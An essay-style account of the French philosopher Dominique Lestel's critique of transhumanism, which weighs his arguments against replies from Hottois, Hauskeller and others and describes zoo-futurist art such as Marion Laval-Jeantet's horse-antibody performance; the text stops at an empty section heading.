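# Dominique Lestel's critique of transhumanism

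## Dominique Lestel, his 2015 book and the movement it criticises

Dominique Lestel (born in Paris in 1961) is a French philosopher and ethologist, or student of animal behaviour, who teaches at the École normale supérieure in Paris. Most of his work concerns how humans live with other beings, first animals and later robots. In 2015 he published *À quoi sert l'homme?* ("What is man for?"), in which he argues against transhumanism, the movement that wants to use technology to overcome human biological limits such as disease, ageing and death. Some transhumanists hope that human minds will one day run on computers and no longer need an animal body. Lestel instead wants humans to become more animal than they are now, and to live alongside machines without becoming machines.

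### From animals to robots

Lestel earned his doctorate at the École des hautes études en sciences sociales, a Paris graduate school of the social sciences, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Dominique Lestel*. According to Creative Disturbance's biographical note, *Dominique Lestel*, he introduced the teaching of cognitive science at the École normale in the 1990s with the physicist Jean-Pierre Nadal and the logician Giuseppe Longo. He helped found its Department of Cognitive Studies before moving to philosophy. Until 2013 he also ran a team on animal behaviour and cognition at the National Museum of Natural History. The same note lists many foreign posts, including ones at MIT, the School of the Art Institute of Chicago and Keio University.

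Lestel first published on animals. *L'Animalité* (1996) is subtitled "essay on the status of the human", and he typically writes about animals partly to find out what humans are. In 2006 he and the primatologists Sabrina Krief and Richard Wrangham published a study of the things of little food value that chimpanzees eat in Kibale National Park in Uganda. They offered it as an example of "etho-ethnology", which holds that a group of chimpanzees has customs that a patient observer can describe much as an ethnologist describes those of a people.

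Lestel practises field philosophy, in which the philosopher gets involved with the part of the world he writes about. Estebanez (2013), in *Penser les communautés hybrides*, introduces him as a field philosopher and names two early influences, Bruno Latour and Isabelle Stengers, both known for writing about how scientists work in practice. With his Italian colleague Egle Barone, Lestel directed a research programme in Amazonia on the life that the Teko, an Amerindian people, share with animals. He later took his method into robotics laboratories, including Gentiane Venture's at the University of Tokyo, according to AIPHI's *Existential machines* (2025), an account of a talk he gave. He drew on these visits for *Machines insurrectionnelles* (2021), a book on robots published with the comics artist Killoffer.

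Lestel calls his overall project philosophical ethology. He asks how humans become what they are through a life shared with animals, plants, fungi, partly autonomous machines and ghosts. Since he includes machines, his objection to transhumanists can hardly be that they let machines into human life. He spent 2018–19 as a fellow at Stanford writing about "existential machines", his term for machines with which humans form emotional ties.

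A field philosopher can watch people with dogs or robots, but can't do fieldwork among people who are three hundred years old or who exist as software. Lestel has to argue about such people without observing them, like anyone else.

### The way to *À quoi sert l'homme?*

In 2010 Lestel published two books relevant to his 2015 book. The first was *L'animal est l'avenir de l'homme* ("The animal is the future of man"), from Fayard, the Paris publisher that also released the later book. Taylor (2011), in *The Bioethics of Reciprocity*, called the 2010 book practical philosophy and noted the reversal in its title. People usually look for animals in the human past. Lestel accepts that humans and animals share an ancestor, but he also places animals in the human future.

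The second book, Lestel and Bardini's *Voyage au bout de l'espèce*, mixed a philosophical anthology with science fiction and, according to its publisher, offered proposals for creating successors to the human race. Lestel was writing about what might come after humans five years before his book against transhumanism, so it would be a mistake to read him as a defender of the species as it stands.

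He also seems to have encountered transhumanists' views at first hand that year. The Future of Humanity Institute (2010), an Oxford research centre led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the founders of organised transhumanism, listed an interview on "transhumanism and transanimalism" among its appearances for June. The entry gives the names of Lestel and his laboratory, the Laboratoire d'Éco-anthropologie et Ethnobiologie, and describes the purpose as grant research on posthumanism and "post animal conditions". It does not name the interviewee or define transanimalism. Since the Institute listed the interview as one of its own appearances, Lestel or someone working with him most likely interviewed a member of the Institute, but the wording is ambiguous.

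*À quoi sert l'homme?* followed in 2015, published by Fayard. French speakers ordinarily use *à quoi sert* to ask what a tool is good for, so Lestel asks about humans as one would about a device. Transhumanism was then becoming fashionable. Deprez (2018) recalled in *Humain, transhumain* that it had been little known in France a few years earlier, but that so many broadcasts and special issues of magazines had since covered it that everyone had heard of Google's wish to end death.

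Lestel explained his position in press interviews and developed it in later articles. *« Posture Zoo-futuriste » et réanimalisation de l'humain* (2020) discusses zoo-futurism, the outlook in which humans seek their future by becoming more animal. *The Animal as the Future of the Human* (2022), which has nearly the same title as his 2010 book, returns to the subject. The following sections base their account of his argument on the interviews and later articles, not on the text of the 2015 book.

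### The transhumanist movement

According to the Institut Diderot's *L'avenir du transhumanisme* (2020), the French engineer Jean Coutrot used the word "transhumanism" in the 1930s, and the French Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin and the biologist Julian Huxley took it up after the Second World War. The present movement is younger and mostly English-speaking. Bostrom's *A history of transhumanist thought* describes how Max More and Tom Morrow started *Extropy Magazine* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. Many people first met transhumanist ideas on the Institute's mailing list. More wrote the first definition of transhumanism in the modern sense, and his own version, extropianism, at first leaned strongly towards libertarianism.

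Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998. They wanted it to be open to transhumanists of all political views, and they wanted a more academically respectable movement, free of the "cultishness" that critics had seen in earlier gatherings. By the mid-2000s the association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries. It became Humanity+ in 2008.

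Its two founding documents were the Transhumanist Declaration and a long list of frequently asked questions, to which more than fifty people contributed comments. Bostrom (1998) announced the Declaration in *Transhumanist Declaration*, a message to fellow transhumanists dated 8 April, and then tried out definitions. He used to tell people that we "can and should" use technology to overcome our biological limitations. After reading a definition by Anders Sandberg, he settled on a longer one, which said that technology will dramatically transform the human condition and that it is good to use rational methods to overcome our biological limitations. The longer version combines a forecast with a value judgement. A critic who doubts the forecast needs quite different arguments from one who accepts it but rejects the judgement.

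Both halves rest on the premise that human nature can change. In *What is Transhumanism?*, Bostrom (1998) contrasted this premise with the assumption, found in nearly all political thinking of the day, that wealth, tools and culture can change while human nature stays the same. Lestel also rejects that assumption, but he disagrees with transhumanists about the direction of the change.

*The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) has 22 authors, including More, Morrow, Pearce and Bostrom. Several people and organisations have since modified the text, and the board of Humanity+ adopted the current eight-point version in March 2009. The signatories "envision the possibility" of overcoming ageing, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering and confinement to the Earth, and they believe that most human potential is still unrealised. They also concede a good deal to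 their critics, warning that the misuse of new technologies could destroy most or all of what people value and adding that "not all change is progress". They call for research, public deliberation and heavy funding to reduce existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. They hold that policy should respect individual rights and take account of future generations. In the last point, they ask for wide personal choice over memory aids, life-extension therapies, reproductive technologies and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival.

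Point seven matters most for a comparison with Lestel. In it the signatories commit themselves to "the well-being of all sentience", meaning every being able to feel, and they list non-human animals alongside humans, future artificial intellects and modified life forms. It would therefore be unfair to accuse the official movement of caring only about humans, though a transhumanist who cares about animals can still want to stop being one.

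Pearce has gone furthest with this concern. He proposes to abolish suffering in humans and other animals, with drugs in the short term and perhaps genetic engineering later. He would also redesign sentient beings so that "gradients of bliss" replace the scale of pain and pleasure. Others differ from him more over politics than biology. The sociologist James Hughes argues for a "democratic transhumanism" in which governments regulate new technologies for safety and ensure that everyone has access to them, whereas the early extropians trusted the market.

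### Three projects under one name

Transhumanism contains at least three projects, and a person can want any one of them without the other two. Critics often treat it as a single plan to escape from the body. In his essay on transhumanist values, Bostrom (2005) lists these as separate options: a radically longer healthy life, the eradication of disease and the augmentation of human capacities.

Biological enhancement means changing a human body or mind so that it exceeds normal capacities, rather than curing an illness. Bostrom's examples include genetic engineering, prosthetics and drugs that improve memory, concentration or mood. Some of these already exist, and none requires a scientific revolution. He thinks society should promote only enhancements that are good for their own sake or also benefit others, such as a better immune system, and not those that help only if other people lack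 them, such as extra height.

Radical life extension aims to slow or reverse ageing. The wish is old. Benjamin Franklin regretted that he could not have himself preserved in a cask of Madeira and woken later. Robert Ettinger proposed a technical way to fulfil it in his 1962 book *The Prospect of Immortality*, which launched cryonics. Two early cryonics organisations went bankrupt and let their patients thaw, and the practice has stayed on the fringe. Advocates of life extension now place most of their hope in medicine for living people.

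Disembodiment is the hope of continuing a human mind without its biological body. The usual proposal is uploading, which Bostrom describes in three steps. Someone scans a particular brain in enough detail, perhaps by feeding thin slices of it into powerful microscopes. From the scan they reconstruct the network of neurons and combine it with computational models of the different types of neuron. Then they run the result on a powerful computer. If it works, the original mind, with its memories and personality, exists as software, which could live in a virtual world or control a robot. An upload might well have a body, though not one that eats or grows, so "disembodiment" is a slightly loose word.

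Of the three, only disembodiment produces a human who is no longer an animal. Someone who takes a memory drug still digests, sleeps and ages, and someone who has stopped ageing still has a metabolism and an evolutionary history. Transhumanists disagree about whether an upload would be conscious and whether the original person would survive the transfer, and Bostrom says explicitly that the movement does not depend on such radical technologies being feasible. The Declaration does not mention uploading. An objection to leaving the animal body therefore applies to a memory drug or a therapy against ageing only if one also argues that these lead towards uploading or spring from the same motive. The Declaration's first point gives some support to the claim of a shared motive, because it lists ageing, weak cognition and confinement to one planet together as things to overcome. A hostile reader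 can see in that list a single attitude towards biology, as an obstacle.

### Posthumanism and the other critics

French writers use the word "posthumanism" in two nearly opposite ways, which adds to the confusion. For the philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier (2023), it is the last stage of transhumanism, in which people leave the body for software. He treats transhumanists and posthumanists as agreeing that what remains to hope for is the end of the human. Herbrechter (2025), in *Ouverture*, uses the word for a critical theory that has nothing to do with upgrades. Its practitioners continue the attack on humanism that Claude Lévi-Strauss, Michel Foucault and others made in the 1960s and 1970s, and extend it by reopening the questions of technology and of the animal.

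Besnier and Herbrechter also disagree about how new transhumanism is. Besnier sees it much more as a rupture than as progress. Herbrechter (2025), in *Humanisme post et trans*, replies in effect that the "new man" is a very old theme and the foundation of every humanism, so people who promise one have not left humanism behind. Lestel shares the critical posthumanists' two questions, and his views on the animal are at least as radical as theirs. Unlike them, he has a programme for how humans should change.

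Lestel also does not fit among the opponents whom transhumanists usually answer. Bostrom calls these opponents bioconservatives, people who oppose using technology to expand human capacities or alter human biology. Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, fears that technical mastery over human nature will deprive sex, eating, work and the life cycle of meaning. Francis Fukuyama thinks that equal rights depend on an undefined "Factor X" that all humans share and that enhancement might destroy. Lestel cannot use Fukuyama's defence because he thinks philosophers and theologians invented the "proper to man", the trait that supposedly separates humans from the animal kingdom, to justify a special status. He is closer to the ecofeminists, some of whom, Bostrom reports, saw biotechnology as the symptom of a control-obsessed and "body-loathing" mindset. The thinkers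 Lestel has tried to introduce to French readers include the Australian ecofeminist philosopher Val Plumwood, the Norwegian Arne Naess and the American Paul Shepard.

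## His case against transhumanism

Lestel was already attacking transhumanists in print in 2011, four years before *À quoi sert l'homme?*. His complaint then was mostly ecological. He argued that people who dream of becoming machines have stopped noticing other living things. In his articles of 2020 and 2022, he relied more on the history of the idea of the "proper to man", and tried to show that transhumanists had inherited it just as it was losing credibility. The two arguments work against different transhumanists, and neither works against all of them.

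### Technology as revenge on the animals

Lestel (2011), in *Emerging Hybrids, Biodiversity & Human Future*, starts from a Greek myth. Epimetheus hands out capacities to the animals and forgets the humans, so Prometheus gives them speech, fire and art to make up for it. Lestel reads this as a story of revenge, in which technology compensates humans for the slight and lets them escape the animal condition. He thinks Westerners have understood their tools this way ever since, first separating themselves from nature, then enslaving it, then setting out to eradicate it. He saw the newest phase, in which they replace nature with an artificial one, beginning with the convergence of nanotechnology, biotechnology and computing.

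Lestel thinks that contempt for animals grew along with this project. His main example is Nicolas Malebranche, the priest and follower of Descartes, who argued that animals have never sinned and therefore cannot suffer. On this view, anyone moved by an animal's pain is deceived by their senses. Lestel argues that people can go on treating animals as machines only if they learn to distrust what they plainly feel.

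This history ends with the posthuman, or transhuman, which Lestel defines as what humans become once they have freed themselves from their animal heritage. Such a person chooses the machine over nature and finds the change easy, because he already thinks of his body as a set of replaceable parts and his mind as software. Lestel cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the cyberneticist Kevin Warwick as believing that humans will be unable to compete with intelligent machines, so the only reasonable course is to merge with them.

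Lestel accuses engineers of working as if no other living beings existed, and he holds that the result is ecological disaster. He calls this way of working "autistic", a crude borrowing from psychiatry. He isn't accusing them of breaking a moral law, and he thinks writers from the Greeks to *Frankenstein* chose the wrong objection when they criticized such plans as hubris. He takes an example from the microbiologist Lynn Margulis, who visited a Star Trek museum and was amazed to find no interest in non-human life. She pointed out that people on a long space voyage would need a whole ecosystem of other organisms, if only to recycle their food waste. Lestel makes the same criticism of transhumanists. In his account, they have stopped thinking about animals altogether, rather than concluding that they can do without them.

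This is wrong as a statement about what transhumanists had written by 2011, because they had already thought a good deal about animals. The Transhumanist Declaration had mentioned non-human animals since 1998. David Pearce had been planning the end of animal suffering since 1995, and in 2008 the Canadian transhumanist George Dvorsky published an article on whether humans ought to raise the intelligence of other species. Lestel might well have disliked what they proposed.

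Margulis's observation also applies to fewer people than Lestel suggests. It holds for astronauts because they need to eat, but a mind running on a computer would need electricity and spare parts, and perhaps no bacteria. The ecological argument therefore applies mainly to transhumanists who want to keep their bodies and live for centuries. They can reasonably reply that someone who expects to be alive in three hundred years has more reason than most to keep the planet habitable.

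Lestel called for "connective technologies", techniques that bring people into contact with the natural world, and he included meditation and shamanic practices among them. He did not conclude that people should give up technology. He called a return to the past an imaginary Eden and thought that doing nothing was suicidal. He wrote this four years before the book, and may not have kept all these claims unchanged in it.

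### The argument from the proper to man

In the later articles, Lestel focuses mostly on an idea that he thinks transhumanists share with earlier humanists. The argument can be set out as the following premises.

1. Western thinkers have defined humans by whatever separates them from animals.
2. They once named the soul as the separating trait, and now they mostly name cognitive skills.
3. Transhumanists complete this tradition by staking the human future on the machine.
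4. No trait does the separating that the tradition asks of it.

If all four hold, transhumanists are trying to perfect something that was never there.

To support the first premise, Lestel cited in 2020 Aristotle, who held that only humans have reason, and Pliny the Elder, who thought tears were the only natural gift unique to humans. In the twentieth century, the German philosophers Max Scheler, Helmuth Plessner and Arnold Gehlen drew on studies of animal behaviour to argue that culture makes humans a very special animal. Lestel adds that no other culture has ever had an equivalent notion. He offers little support for this sweeping claim, but his argument doesn't need it, since transhumanism developed in the West.

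The second premise adapts the medieval Christian belief that the soul set humans apart and showed itself in speech and reason. Secular thinkers stopped appealing to the soul but still treated speech and reason as what makes humans distinct. In 2022 Lestel called the result a hybrid, partly zoological and partly metaphysical, because it gives an ordinary natural trait such as language the role that the soul used to have.

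Lestel gives the third premise a single sentence in 2020, where he writes that the obsession with a humanity detached from animality reaches its peak in transhumanism. He quotes no transhumanist in support, though he could have quoted Max More's "Letter to Mother Nature". Michael Hauskeller, then a philosopher at the University of Exeter, discusses the letter in *Le transhumanisme et les animaux* (2018). In it, More thanks nature for her gifts and then announces that humans will correct the defects natural selection has left in them. He says they will choose the form of their own bodies and will not limit themselves by remaining purely biological organisms. Hauskeller comments that More makes deliberate self-creation the mark of humanity, and that More's humans would leave behind exactly what they share with other animals. The premise looks right, at least for More.

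### Why the dividing line fails

Lestel has four reasons for his last premise, and they are of uneven quality.

Lestel begins with counter-examples to human uniqueness. Researchers of animal behaviour have spent decades finding supposedly human traits in other species, and by 2022 he thought it almost impossible to name one that no other animal has "in one form or another". That qualification is important, because a defender of human uniqueness will say that a chimpanzee's gestures are a form of language only in a generous sense.

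Lestel's next reason addresses that reply, because he thinks the concepts themselves are poor. He takes a case from the primatologist Barbara King, in which a chimpanzee mother lets only her son steal the food she is about to eat. He learns from this what is edible and what to avoid. King thinks this can count as passive teaching. If so, people who said that only humans teach had pictured teaching as something like a classroom. The example is a good one, but it can also be used against Lestel. If researchers may widen a concept until an animal fits it, counter-examples become easy to find, and a critic can insist that a teacher must intend to teach. King's chimpanzees do show that nobody can settle the question by observation until people agree on what counts as teaching.

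He also suspects that the list of human traits is ethnocentric. Some peoples, he suggests, may have skills that Westerners have lost or never developed, such as the ability to interact with ghosts. Readers who don't believe in ghosts will reject this example, though a less contentious one would have supported his point equally well. Even if he is right, this shows only that Europeans may have drawn up a parochial list, not that a philosopher who knew more cultures couldn't draw up a good one.

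The remaining reason is the newest, and Lestel considers it the most troublesome. What is proper to man now consists almost wholly of cognitive skills, so machines can compete for it. His example is AlphaGo, which he says beat the world champion at Go in 2017. He wrote in 2022 that nobody can name something humans can do that a machine never will. By 2026, AI systems were proving mathematical theorems that human experts had failed to prove for decades.

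This last reason doesn't quite prove what Lestel wants it to prove. The proper to man is supposed to separate humans from *animals*, and AlphaGo is not an animal. If only humans and computers could reason about strategy, that ability would still distinguish humans from chimpanzees. A transhumanist could also use the success of AI to argue against Lestel. In his own 2011 account, Brooks and Warwick argue that if thinking is what matters about humans, and machines think better, then humans should join the machines. Lestel concludes instead that humans should stop basing their identity on cognition. The success of AI doesn't show which conclusion is right, because choosing between them requires a prior judgment about whether it is better to be a good thinker or a living animal.

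Lestel makes his best argument before he starts counting counter-examples. Many animals have a trait that no other animal has, and nobody supposes that this takes them out of the animal kingdom. If grammar really is unique to humans, then humans are the animals with grammar. This argument doesn't rely on chimpanzees or computers, so it would hold even if every counter-example were mistaken.

Lestel admits that humanists can still defend the special status of humans in two ways. The first is to say that humans alone combine all the traits that other species have singly. The second is to follow the American philosopher Cora Diamond, who treats the special status as a matter of culture. In Lestel's summary, she holds that refusing to eat humans is part of what makes them human, rather than a result of finding out that they are human. No experiment on chimpanzees or computers could refute this,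 because Diamond doesn't base the status on a trait. Lestel doesn't answer either defence. He prefers to keep a special status for humans but reverse its meaning, so that they are the animals best able to draw close to all the others.

A more general problem is that the history of an idea does not discredit the people who hold it. Chemistry developed partly from alchemy and is no less sound for that. To damage transhumanism, Lestel has to show that transhumanists still rely on the proper to man, and many have no need to. Someone who wants a drug against Alzheimer's disease, or another fifty years with her grandchildren, does not need a theory about what separates her from a chimpanzee, since humans share the wish to stay alive with other animals.

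### A "sanitized and devitalized future"

Lestel comes closest to saying what would be bad about a transhumanist world in a short passage of the 2022 article. He writes that transhumanists dream of perfect, immortal machines immune to disease, and he calls this a "sanitized and devitalized future". He proposes instead that humans become more animal.

Lestel's image of a sanitized hospital is insulting, but it isn't yet an objection, since most people would be glad to have one. To make it an objection, he has to add that exposure to illness, decay and death is worth something, so that people who escaped it would lose something. He doesn't argue for this in the articles of 2020 or 2022. One can tell from his taste in art that he believes something like it. In 2020 he wrote admiringly about a performer who had herself injected with horse antibodies, at some risk of a fatal reaction. But his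 admiration for the risk she took doesn't show that a life without risk is poorer.

Another French philosopher, Francis Wolff, does supply an argument. According to a 2019 review of his work in La Vie des idées, no machine has ever had toothache, because a machine has no body in the proper sense and so no first-person experience. Wolff concludes that their animality separates humans from machines, and that freeing people from birth, pain, disability, ageing and death would destroy their humanity.

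The items on Wolff's list differ too much to be judged together. Curing a toothache does not make someone less human, and a vaccine or a hip replacement probably doesn't either. Death is more plausibly essential to being human. Many people think that having an end gives a life its shape, and that courage and urgency would mean little to someone who could not die. Even so, Wolff shows at most that an undying being would not be human. Transhumanists will readily accept that conclusion and ask why it is an objection.

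Lestel would find this hard to answer, because he doesn't think people have to stay within their species either, and wants them to explore others. So he can't adopt Wolff's conclusion that humanity is what should be protected. He has to say that life should be protected, meaning metabolic life, in which bodies feed on and infect one another. That position would be distinctive, and it would explain why he chose the word "devitalized". It would also give him a strong argument against uploading, but hardly any argument against a memory drug.

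Some philosophers make that division openly. Catalán (2025) interviewed the Spanish philosopher of science Antonio Diéguez in *Debemos estar abiertos a la posibilidad de mejoras humanas éticamente aceptables*. Diéguez regards the promise of eternal life as pure science fiction. He thinks an improved and longer human life is already possible, and that the real task is to make it equally available and regulate it so that it doesn't violate people's rights. Lestel offers no comparable test for telling an acceptable enhancement from a bad one.

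### Hottois and the natural cyborg

The Belgian philosopher of technology Gilbert Hottois, who sympathised with transhumanists without calling himself one, gave a reply that is awkward for Lestel because the two share so many premises. Deprez sets it out in his review of Hottois's 2017 book, *Philosophie et idéologies trans/posthumanistes*. Hottois holds that humans are natural cyborgs, creatures who have always lived through their techniques. He considers language one technique among others and denies that it lifted humanity out of the animal condition, which is close to Lestel's own view. Hottois also agrees that the species has no fixed nature, and he too looks to artists who alter their bodies, such as the Australian Stelarc, who had an ear grafted onto his forearm.

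Hottois draws the opposite conclusion from these premises. If nothing fixes what humans are, he argues, they are free to modify themselves, and technology serves that freedom. The border between repairing a body and improving it fades. Enhancement becomes an individual right and even a collective duty, because ethics requires people to fight suffering and death. Hottois therefore attributes the wish for a much longer life to the natural desire to go on existing, not to egotism.

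If Hottois is right, one can be a transhumanist while rejecting the proper to man, so Lestel's third premise describes at most some transhumanists. In his preface to the book, Jean-Yves Goffi adds that one should study transhumanism for itself and not as the symptom of something else. Lestel treats it as a symptom of a Western quarrel with animals that began in Greece.

Hottois also aims at "amortality", which is less than the immortality Lestel attacks. An amortal person will not die of disease or old age but could still fall under a bus. She remains vulnerable and, if she keeps her body, remains an animal, so Lestel's objection to "immortal machines" does not apply to her. However, Hottois calls the transfer of minds to computers a central idea of posthumanism, often dismissed as far-fetched, so a critic who concentrates on it is not attacking a mere fringe.

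Deprez admires the book but thinks Hottois is too serene about politics. Transhumanists promise that everyone will be free to refuse enhancement. Deprez objects that where people compete for jobs, this freedom may exist only in theory, since those who refuse will fall behind those who accept. Transhumanists see the danger of a two-tier society and propose enhancement for all, but that would not reduce the pressure to keep upgrading. Diéguez suspects some voices in the technology industry of using futurist "charlatanry" to hide their economic interests, and Wolff describes transhumanist salvation as individual, and in particular as the power of the powerful.

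These objections are more practical than Lestel's, and they apply to the modest enhancements that his argument about animality does not cover. He says little about money or class in his articles. When he wrote in 2011 that Western technology serves only humans, he was contrasting humans with other species and did not ask which humans it serves.

### What transhumanists would do for animals

Lestel was wrong to say that transhumanists ignore animals. Hauskeller examined what they had written about animals in an essay first published in English in 2017 as *How to Become a Post-Dog*, and he makes a more damaging charge. He grants that their concern for animals may be well meant, but he sees it as pity rather than compassion, and he argues that if they acted on it, there would be no animals left.

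He builds the argument from transhumanists' own commitments. Most transhumanists agree with utilitarians that any being able to suffer deserves moral consideration. They also think that biological limits make human lives poor, and that reason gives humans both the means and the duty to overcome them. By this reasoning, other animals must have even poorer lives because their limits are tighter, and humans owe them help because they can't free themselves. James Hughes, who advocates a "democratic transhumanism", compares this to the duty to educate children and treat the mentally ill, and says that humans have as much obligation to enhance "disabled" animal citizens as disabled human ones. Dvorsky calls the process uplift, a term he takes from the novelist David Brin, and hopes that animals given greater intelligence could take part in political life.

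Hauskeller answers that a crow who writes poetry is no longer a crow. On the transhumanist view, improving an animal means turning it into something else, and the only good animal is an ex-animal. He finds this attitude in one of Brin's novels, where an uplifted chimpanzee loses his temper and attacks a man, and a human supervisor rebukes him for behaving like an animal. The chimpanzee recoils as if slapped. Pearce goes further with predators, likening cats to psychopaths. He would convert carnivores into herbivores, or let them disappear if that proved impossible.

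Pearce can reply that he cares about what individuals feel, and that a species has no feelings. It would be odd to object to sparing a zebra from being eaten alive because doing so changes the nature of lions. Hauskeller's argument is weaker against Pearce's wish to relieve pain than against Dvorsky's wish to raise intelligence, since an animal in less pain is still recognisably the same animal. The Declaration also does not commit transhumanists to uplift, since one can promote a dolphin's well-being by leaving it clean water and fish.

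Hauskeller appeals to freedom to argue against uplift itself. In Kafka's story "A Report to an Academy", hunters capture an ape and put him in a cage that is too small. He realizes that he will be kept in a cage as long as he is an ape, so he learns to drink, talk and behave like a man. He later insists that he found a way out, not freedom. Hauskeller uses the story to distinguish the autonomy that transhumanists want to extend from the freedom of a wild animal, which is to live as the kind of being it is, without pressure to become another.

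Lestel could use nearly all of this. It repairs his 2011 claim and gives his third premise the textual support he left out. He would have trouble only with Hauskeller's idea of freedom, because in 2020 he described being a human "like any other" as a default choice that people may decline. If people may leave the kind of life they were born to, he would have to object to uplift because the dolphin had no say, not merely because uplift takes it out of its own kind of life.

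## Becoming more animal as an alternative to enhancement

In *L'animal est l'avenir de l'homme* (2010), Lestel mostly asked people to think better of animals and treat them better. According to Taylor, he starts by defending animals against the usual excuses for ignoring them, such as the claim that suffering children must be saved first. He then describes animals as partners with whom humans can hold a kind of dialogue. He argues that humans owe them an infinite debt, partly because the human spirit needs animals to become and remain human. The book ends with a chapter on reciprocity, by which he means lasting dependence and obligation, closer to kinship than to an exchange of favours.

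Accepting these ideas doesn't require anyone to change species, but Lestel went further in a 2013 lecture at the ENSAD, a Paris school of decorative arts, where he first used the term "zoo-futurism". He now thought that humans should no longer be content to live with other animals, but should find ways to live inside them and let them live inside humans.

Lestel calls the process of becoming more animal reanimalization and denies that it is a return to the past. In *The Animality to Come*, he complains that Darwin's followers turned animality into a matter of ancestry. He thinks that saying we *were* animals is an elegant way to get rid of them. He grants that humans might really free themselves from animality one day, but he finds it more plausible that they will become closer to animals than ever.

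Lestel still allows humans a special status as the animals best able to draw close to all the others. This is more plausible as a claim about how many kinds of animal humans can draw close to. It can't depend on how close they come, since a tapeworm lives inside its host, which is closer than any artist has come to another animal. But a tapeworm has few hosts, whereas a human can dance like a crane, train a dog and build a device that imitates a bat's sonar. Lestel attributes this range to a "cultural and technical capacity", yet the older philosophers also used culture and technology to separate humans from animals. He disagrees with them more about how humans should use their capacities than about what those capacities are.

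### Six stages

In the 2020 article, Lestel calls his work speculative and does not claim to have discovered a movement. He writes that he has done no empirical survey and that none of the artists he discusses calls herself a zoo-futurist. He deliberately mixes films, novels, performances and observed behaviour because he treats art as a laboratory for practices that are only beginning. He sorts his examples into six stages that follow a logical order, though a person can reach one without passing through the stage before it.

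1. Fiction. In Jacques Tourneur's film *Cat People* (1942), a family descends from panthers, and its women cannot sleep with a man without killing him.
2. Imitation. "Human pups" are adults who dress as dogs, eat from bowls and have their bellies rubbed. The practice comes from sadomasochistic circles but has spread beyond them.
3. Technical devices. The artists Anne Cleary and Denis Connolly build aluminium helmets with mirrors and lenses that imitate an animal's field of vision, such as the 350 degrees that a horse can see.
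4. Changes to metabolism. The French artist Marion Laval-Jeantet took horse antibodies into her blood.
5. Bearing another species' young. In *I Wanna Deliver a Dolphin* (2013), the artist Ai Hasegawa imagines women carrying the young of endangered species, and acts out the birth of a dolphin on video.
6. Becoming plant-like. The anthropologist Natasha Myers danced the movements of plants and reported that she had acquired new, "vegetalised" senses. Lestel says that this stage leads out of animality altogether.

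Only Laval-Jeantet changed the chemistry of her body. Hasegawa staged the birth, and the helmets are worn only temporarily. Lestel himself calls it illusory to hope to see as a member of another species does. One human pup says that being a dog is part of his identity, but that he can go for months without it.

These examples can't support all of Lestel's claims. In 2022 he wrote that a growing number of people want to become animals through changes to their anatomy and metabolism, and that more and more people feel they belong to another species, but he gives no figures for either claim. His position is easier to defend when he calls zoo-futurism both a philosophical hypothesis and a science-fiction scenario, and bets that more people will accept it in twenty or fifty years.

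### The horse in Ljubljana

Laval-Jeantet works with Benoît Mangin as the duo Art Orienté Objet. In *Interspécificité*, Laval-Jeantet (2011) recounts how she prepared the performance *Que le cheval vive en moi* ("May the horse live in me"). Few scientists could tell her which parts of an animal's blood a person could safely receive. She eventually found research centres outside Europe that still studied animal blood as a therapy, and approached them as a researcher in neuropsychology, without mentioning art. One centre offered her a choice of cow, pig, sheep or horse. She chose the horse partly because she didn't know horses and was rather afraid of them.

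In a test with whole blood from both species, the human and horse cells destroyed each other. She therefore had to use serum without the horse's red and white blood cells but with its immunoglobulins, the proteins that act as antibodies. Lestel's 2022 description, "injected with horse blood", overstates what she received. For three months she took weekly injections of different families of immunoglobulins, hoping to avoid anaphylactic shock, a sudden and sometimes fatal allergic reaction, when she took them all together. The laboratory refused to take part in the combined dose, so she decided on it alone.

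On 22 February 2011, at the Kapelica gallery in Ljubljana, Mangin injected three ampoules of serum containing about forty families of immunoglobulins into her right arm. About sixty people watched, and first-aid workers stood by. She soon had a fever. She put on stilts made to look like a horse's legs and walked twice round the room beside a real horse, with her hand on its back. An assistant then drew fifteen tubes of her blood for Mangin to freeze-dry. Some of it clotted almost at once, which she took as a sign of severe inflammation.

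The effects lasted eight days. She slept about four hours a night, in two stretches. She was always hungry but couldn't digest anything. She felt powerful, yet a tap on the shoulder terrified her, and she couldn't face the metro. She gave a university class that she thinks was probably incoherent, and she didn't care. Then she slept for eighteen hours and felt low for a month.

Laval-Jeantet was sure at the time that some of this came from the horse. She reasoned that a powerful primate is not afraid, so a combination of power and fear could not be a primate's. She later asked Miranda Grounds, a biologist at the University of Western Australia, whether the sensations were equine or merely the result of inflammation. Grounds thought both had probably played a part. Grounds and another professor, Jean-Claude Lecron, also told her that immunoglobulins are highly specific, both to the receptors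 they act on and to the organism that makes them. Laval-Jeantet concluded that her fear and appetite were possibly a horse's.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because an antibody can be specific to its target without carrying the temperament of the animal that made it. Doctors began treating diphtheria with horse serum in the 1890s and still use horse antibodies against some snake venoms. The known side effects include fever, rashes and aching joints, but not a fear of sudden noises. The comparison isn't exact, because her mixture was unusual and she chose some of it for its effect on hormones and nerves. Still, fever and lack of sleep can make anyone jumpy. She was also taking anti-inflammatory drugs, had followed a strict diet for months, and knew which animal she was supposed to feel like. To separate any effect of the horse antibodies from the effects of fever, researchers would have to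 give volunteers antibodies from different species without telling them which, and an ethics committee is unlikely to approve that.

That leaves one woman's report of a very strange week. It is honest and often funny, and it shows that a person can survive a large dose of foreign antibodies. A biologist Grounds knew had tried the same with pig antibodies and spent about a week in a coma. The gallery claims much more in a statement published by STWST, crediting the performance with having "radically redefined the animality of humans".

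The case is also weaker evidence of a new cultural trend than it looks, because Laval-Jeantet had read Lestel before he cited her as a sign of a desire at work in Western societies. To explain her motives, she quotes his 2007 book *Les amis de mes amis* on the curiosity that some humans have always felt about animals.

### Does a vague border let anyone through?

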